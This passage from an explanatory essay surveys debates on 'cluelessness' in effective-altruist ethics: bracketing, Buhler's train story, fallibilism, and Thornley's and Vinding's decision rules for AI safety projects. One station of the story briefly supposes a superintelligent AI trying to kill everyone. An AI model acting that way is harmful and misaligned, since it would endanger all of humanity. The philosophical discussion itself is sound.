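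One proposal starts with individual people. Suppose a choice between A and B affects three people, and we can't rule out either of two sets of beliefs.

| Person | Gain from choosing A, on one set of beliefs | Gain from choosing A, on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | −1 | −1 |
| Ben | 5 | −3 |
| Cal | −3 | 5 |
| **Total** | 1 | 1 |

In *bottom-up* bracketing, we consider each person separately. We are clueless about Ben and Cal, so only Ana's loss counts, and we should choose B. In *top-down* bracketing, we look for the largest group about which we aren't clueless. Here that group is all three people, who gain 1 in total, so we should choose A. With the bottom-up version we take each person's complaint seriously, but in this case we choose the option that does less good on either set of beliefs.

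Bracketing seems to favour projects with clear near-term benefits over most work on the far future. It might support the training method because the method makes today's models more reliable, but that isn't why its developers consider it important. DiGiovanni's earlier conditions for helping within a limited domain could likewise justify a safety project as a way to protect particular people over the next few years, without establishing that it makes the future better overall.

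### Where cluelessness begins

DiGiovanni's rule implies that two options are incomparable when beliefs are sufficiently vague, but it doesn't specify how vague they must be. *The Train to Arbitraryland* (Buhler, 2026) explores this question through a short story. Passengers try to leave a train before it reaches a country where people's views on how to do good are no better justified than the opposite views. Each station is a choice, and the choices gradually become more realistic.

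At the earliest station, a passenger can decline to press a button that is certain to cause human extinction. If extinction would be bad, the choice is easy. At the next, the passenger can stop a superintelligent AI from trying to kill everyone. This choice is slightly less clear, because humanity might survive the attempt and become more careful. Buhler compares this to forest fires, where putting out every small fire can make later ones worse.

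At later stations the would-be killers are less capable, so humanity is more likely to survive and learn something. Further on, the passenger tries to persuade the US government to take nuclear risks more seriously, which might also make it more afraid of Russia and more willing to retaliate. At a station after that, the passenger recruits people to work on AI safety. The story's guide gets off well before any realistic choice, but admits she can't say exactly where the border lies.

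Buhler concludes that cluelessness can't apply to every imaginable choice, and that its defenders need to explain why it applies to every real one. A commenter replied that pressing the button is an easy case only because its description includes the long-term result, which descriptions of real actions don't. The AI example partly answers this objection because the attempt might fail, but the passenger still knows far more about the likely result than anyone knows about the likely result of a real safety project.

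DiGiovanni's test is whether the comparison changes when we make different arbitrary choices about the details. The test is sensible, but people can apply it differently to the same project.

*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, another Forum essay, objects that a question can be hard without being impossible to answer. It takes cluelessness to be the claim that nobody can realistically form a reasonable judgement, however carefully they investigate, which is far stronger than saying we don't yet know. DiGiovanni's claim is weaker because it is about what we can justify now. In a comment that Buhler quotes, he accepts that with much more evidence and better models we might be able to compare some actions.

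### Looking for a less demanding rule

In August, the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) invited people to criticize the argument. According to Aldred's *Results* (2026), it attracted 76 essays, and the three judges, including DiGiovanni, said none had significantly changed their minds. They did not award the top prize of up to \$50,000. Two of the winning essays accept that expected value can be a set but try to get more guidance from that set.

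Thornley (2026), in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions*, points out that a third option can rule out one that survives every comparison in pairs. Suppose nobody can say how likely some event is. One bet pays 100 if it happens, another pays 100 if it doesn't, and a safe option always pays 40. Neither bet is better than the safe option on every probability. But tossing a coin to choose between the bets has an expected value of 50, whatever the probability $q$ of the event:

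$$\tfrac12(100q)+\tfrac12\big(100(1-q)\big)=50$$

The safe option is therefore a mistake even for someone who is clueless about the event. Thornley suggests choosing an action that is uniquely best under at least one member of the set of beliefs, since this objection never applies to such an action.

It is harder to tell which real actions qualify. Thornley proposed comparing an action with slight variations, such as donating a cent more or less, but conceded after a reader's criticism that this test doesn't work. Thornley's rule can also allow very different options. One judge gave the example of an employee of a relatively responsible AI company, who could stay or leave to campaign for a pause in AI development. The rule would allow either, even though staying might be best on one set of beliefs and terrible on another, which recommends leaving.

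Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, objects that under DiGiovanni's rule a single dissenting member of the set can make two options incomparable. He would measure how strongly the set favours one option. In one of his formulas, $m$ is the midpoint of an option's expected values and $h$ is half the width of their range:

$$d=\frac{m_A-m_B}{h_A+h_B}$$

If a project's value is between −1 and 9 and the value of doing nothing is exactly 0, then $d=4/5=0.8$. For a project with a value between −9 and 11, $d$ is only 0.1. DiGiovanni's rule treats both projects as incomparable with doing nothing, while Vinding's favours the first much more strongly than the second.

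This method is weak because midpoints depend entirely on the most extreme estimates. The first two calculations from DiGiovanni's table gave +0.0058 and −0.0122, for which $d$ is about −0.36, a moderate case against the research. If the worst result were −0.0042 instead, $d$ would be +0.16, which would favor the research. One of the judges thought the boundaries of our beliefs were too fuzzy for anyone to calculate such figures in practice. With degrees of support, we can still say that one unclear project looks more promising than another, but anyone using them for AI safety would first have to justify the ends of the ranges.
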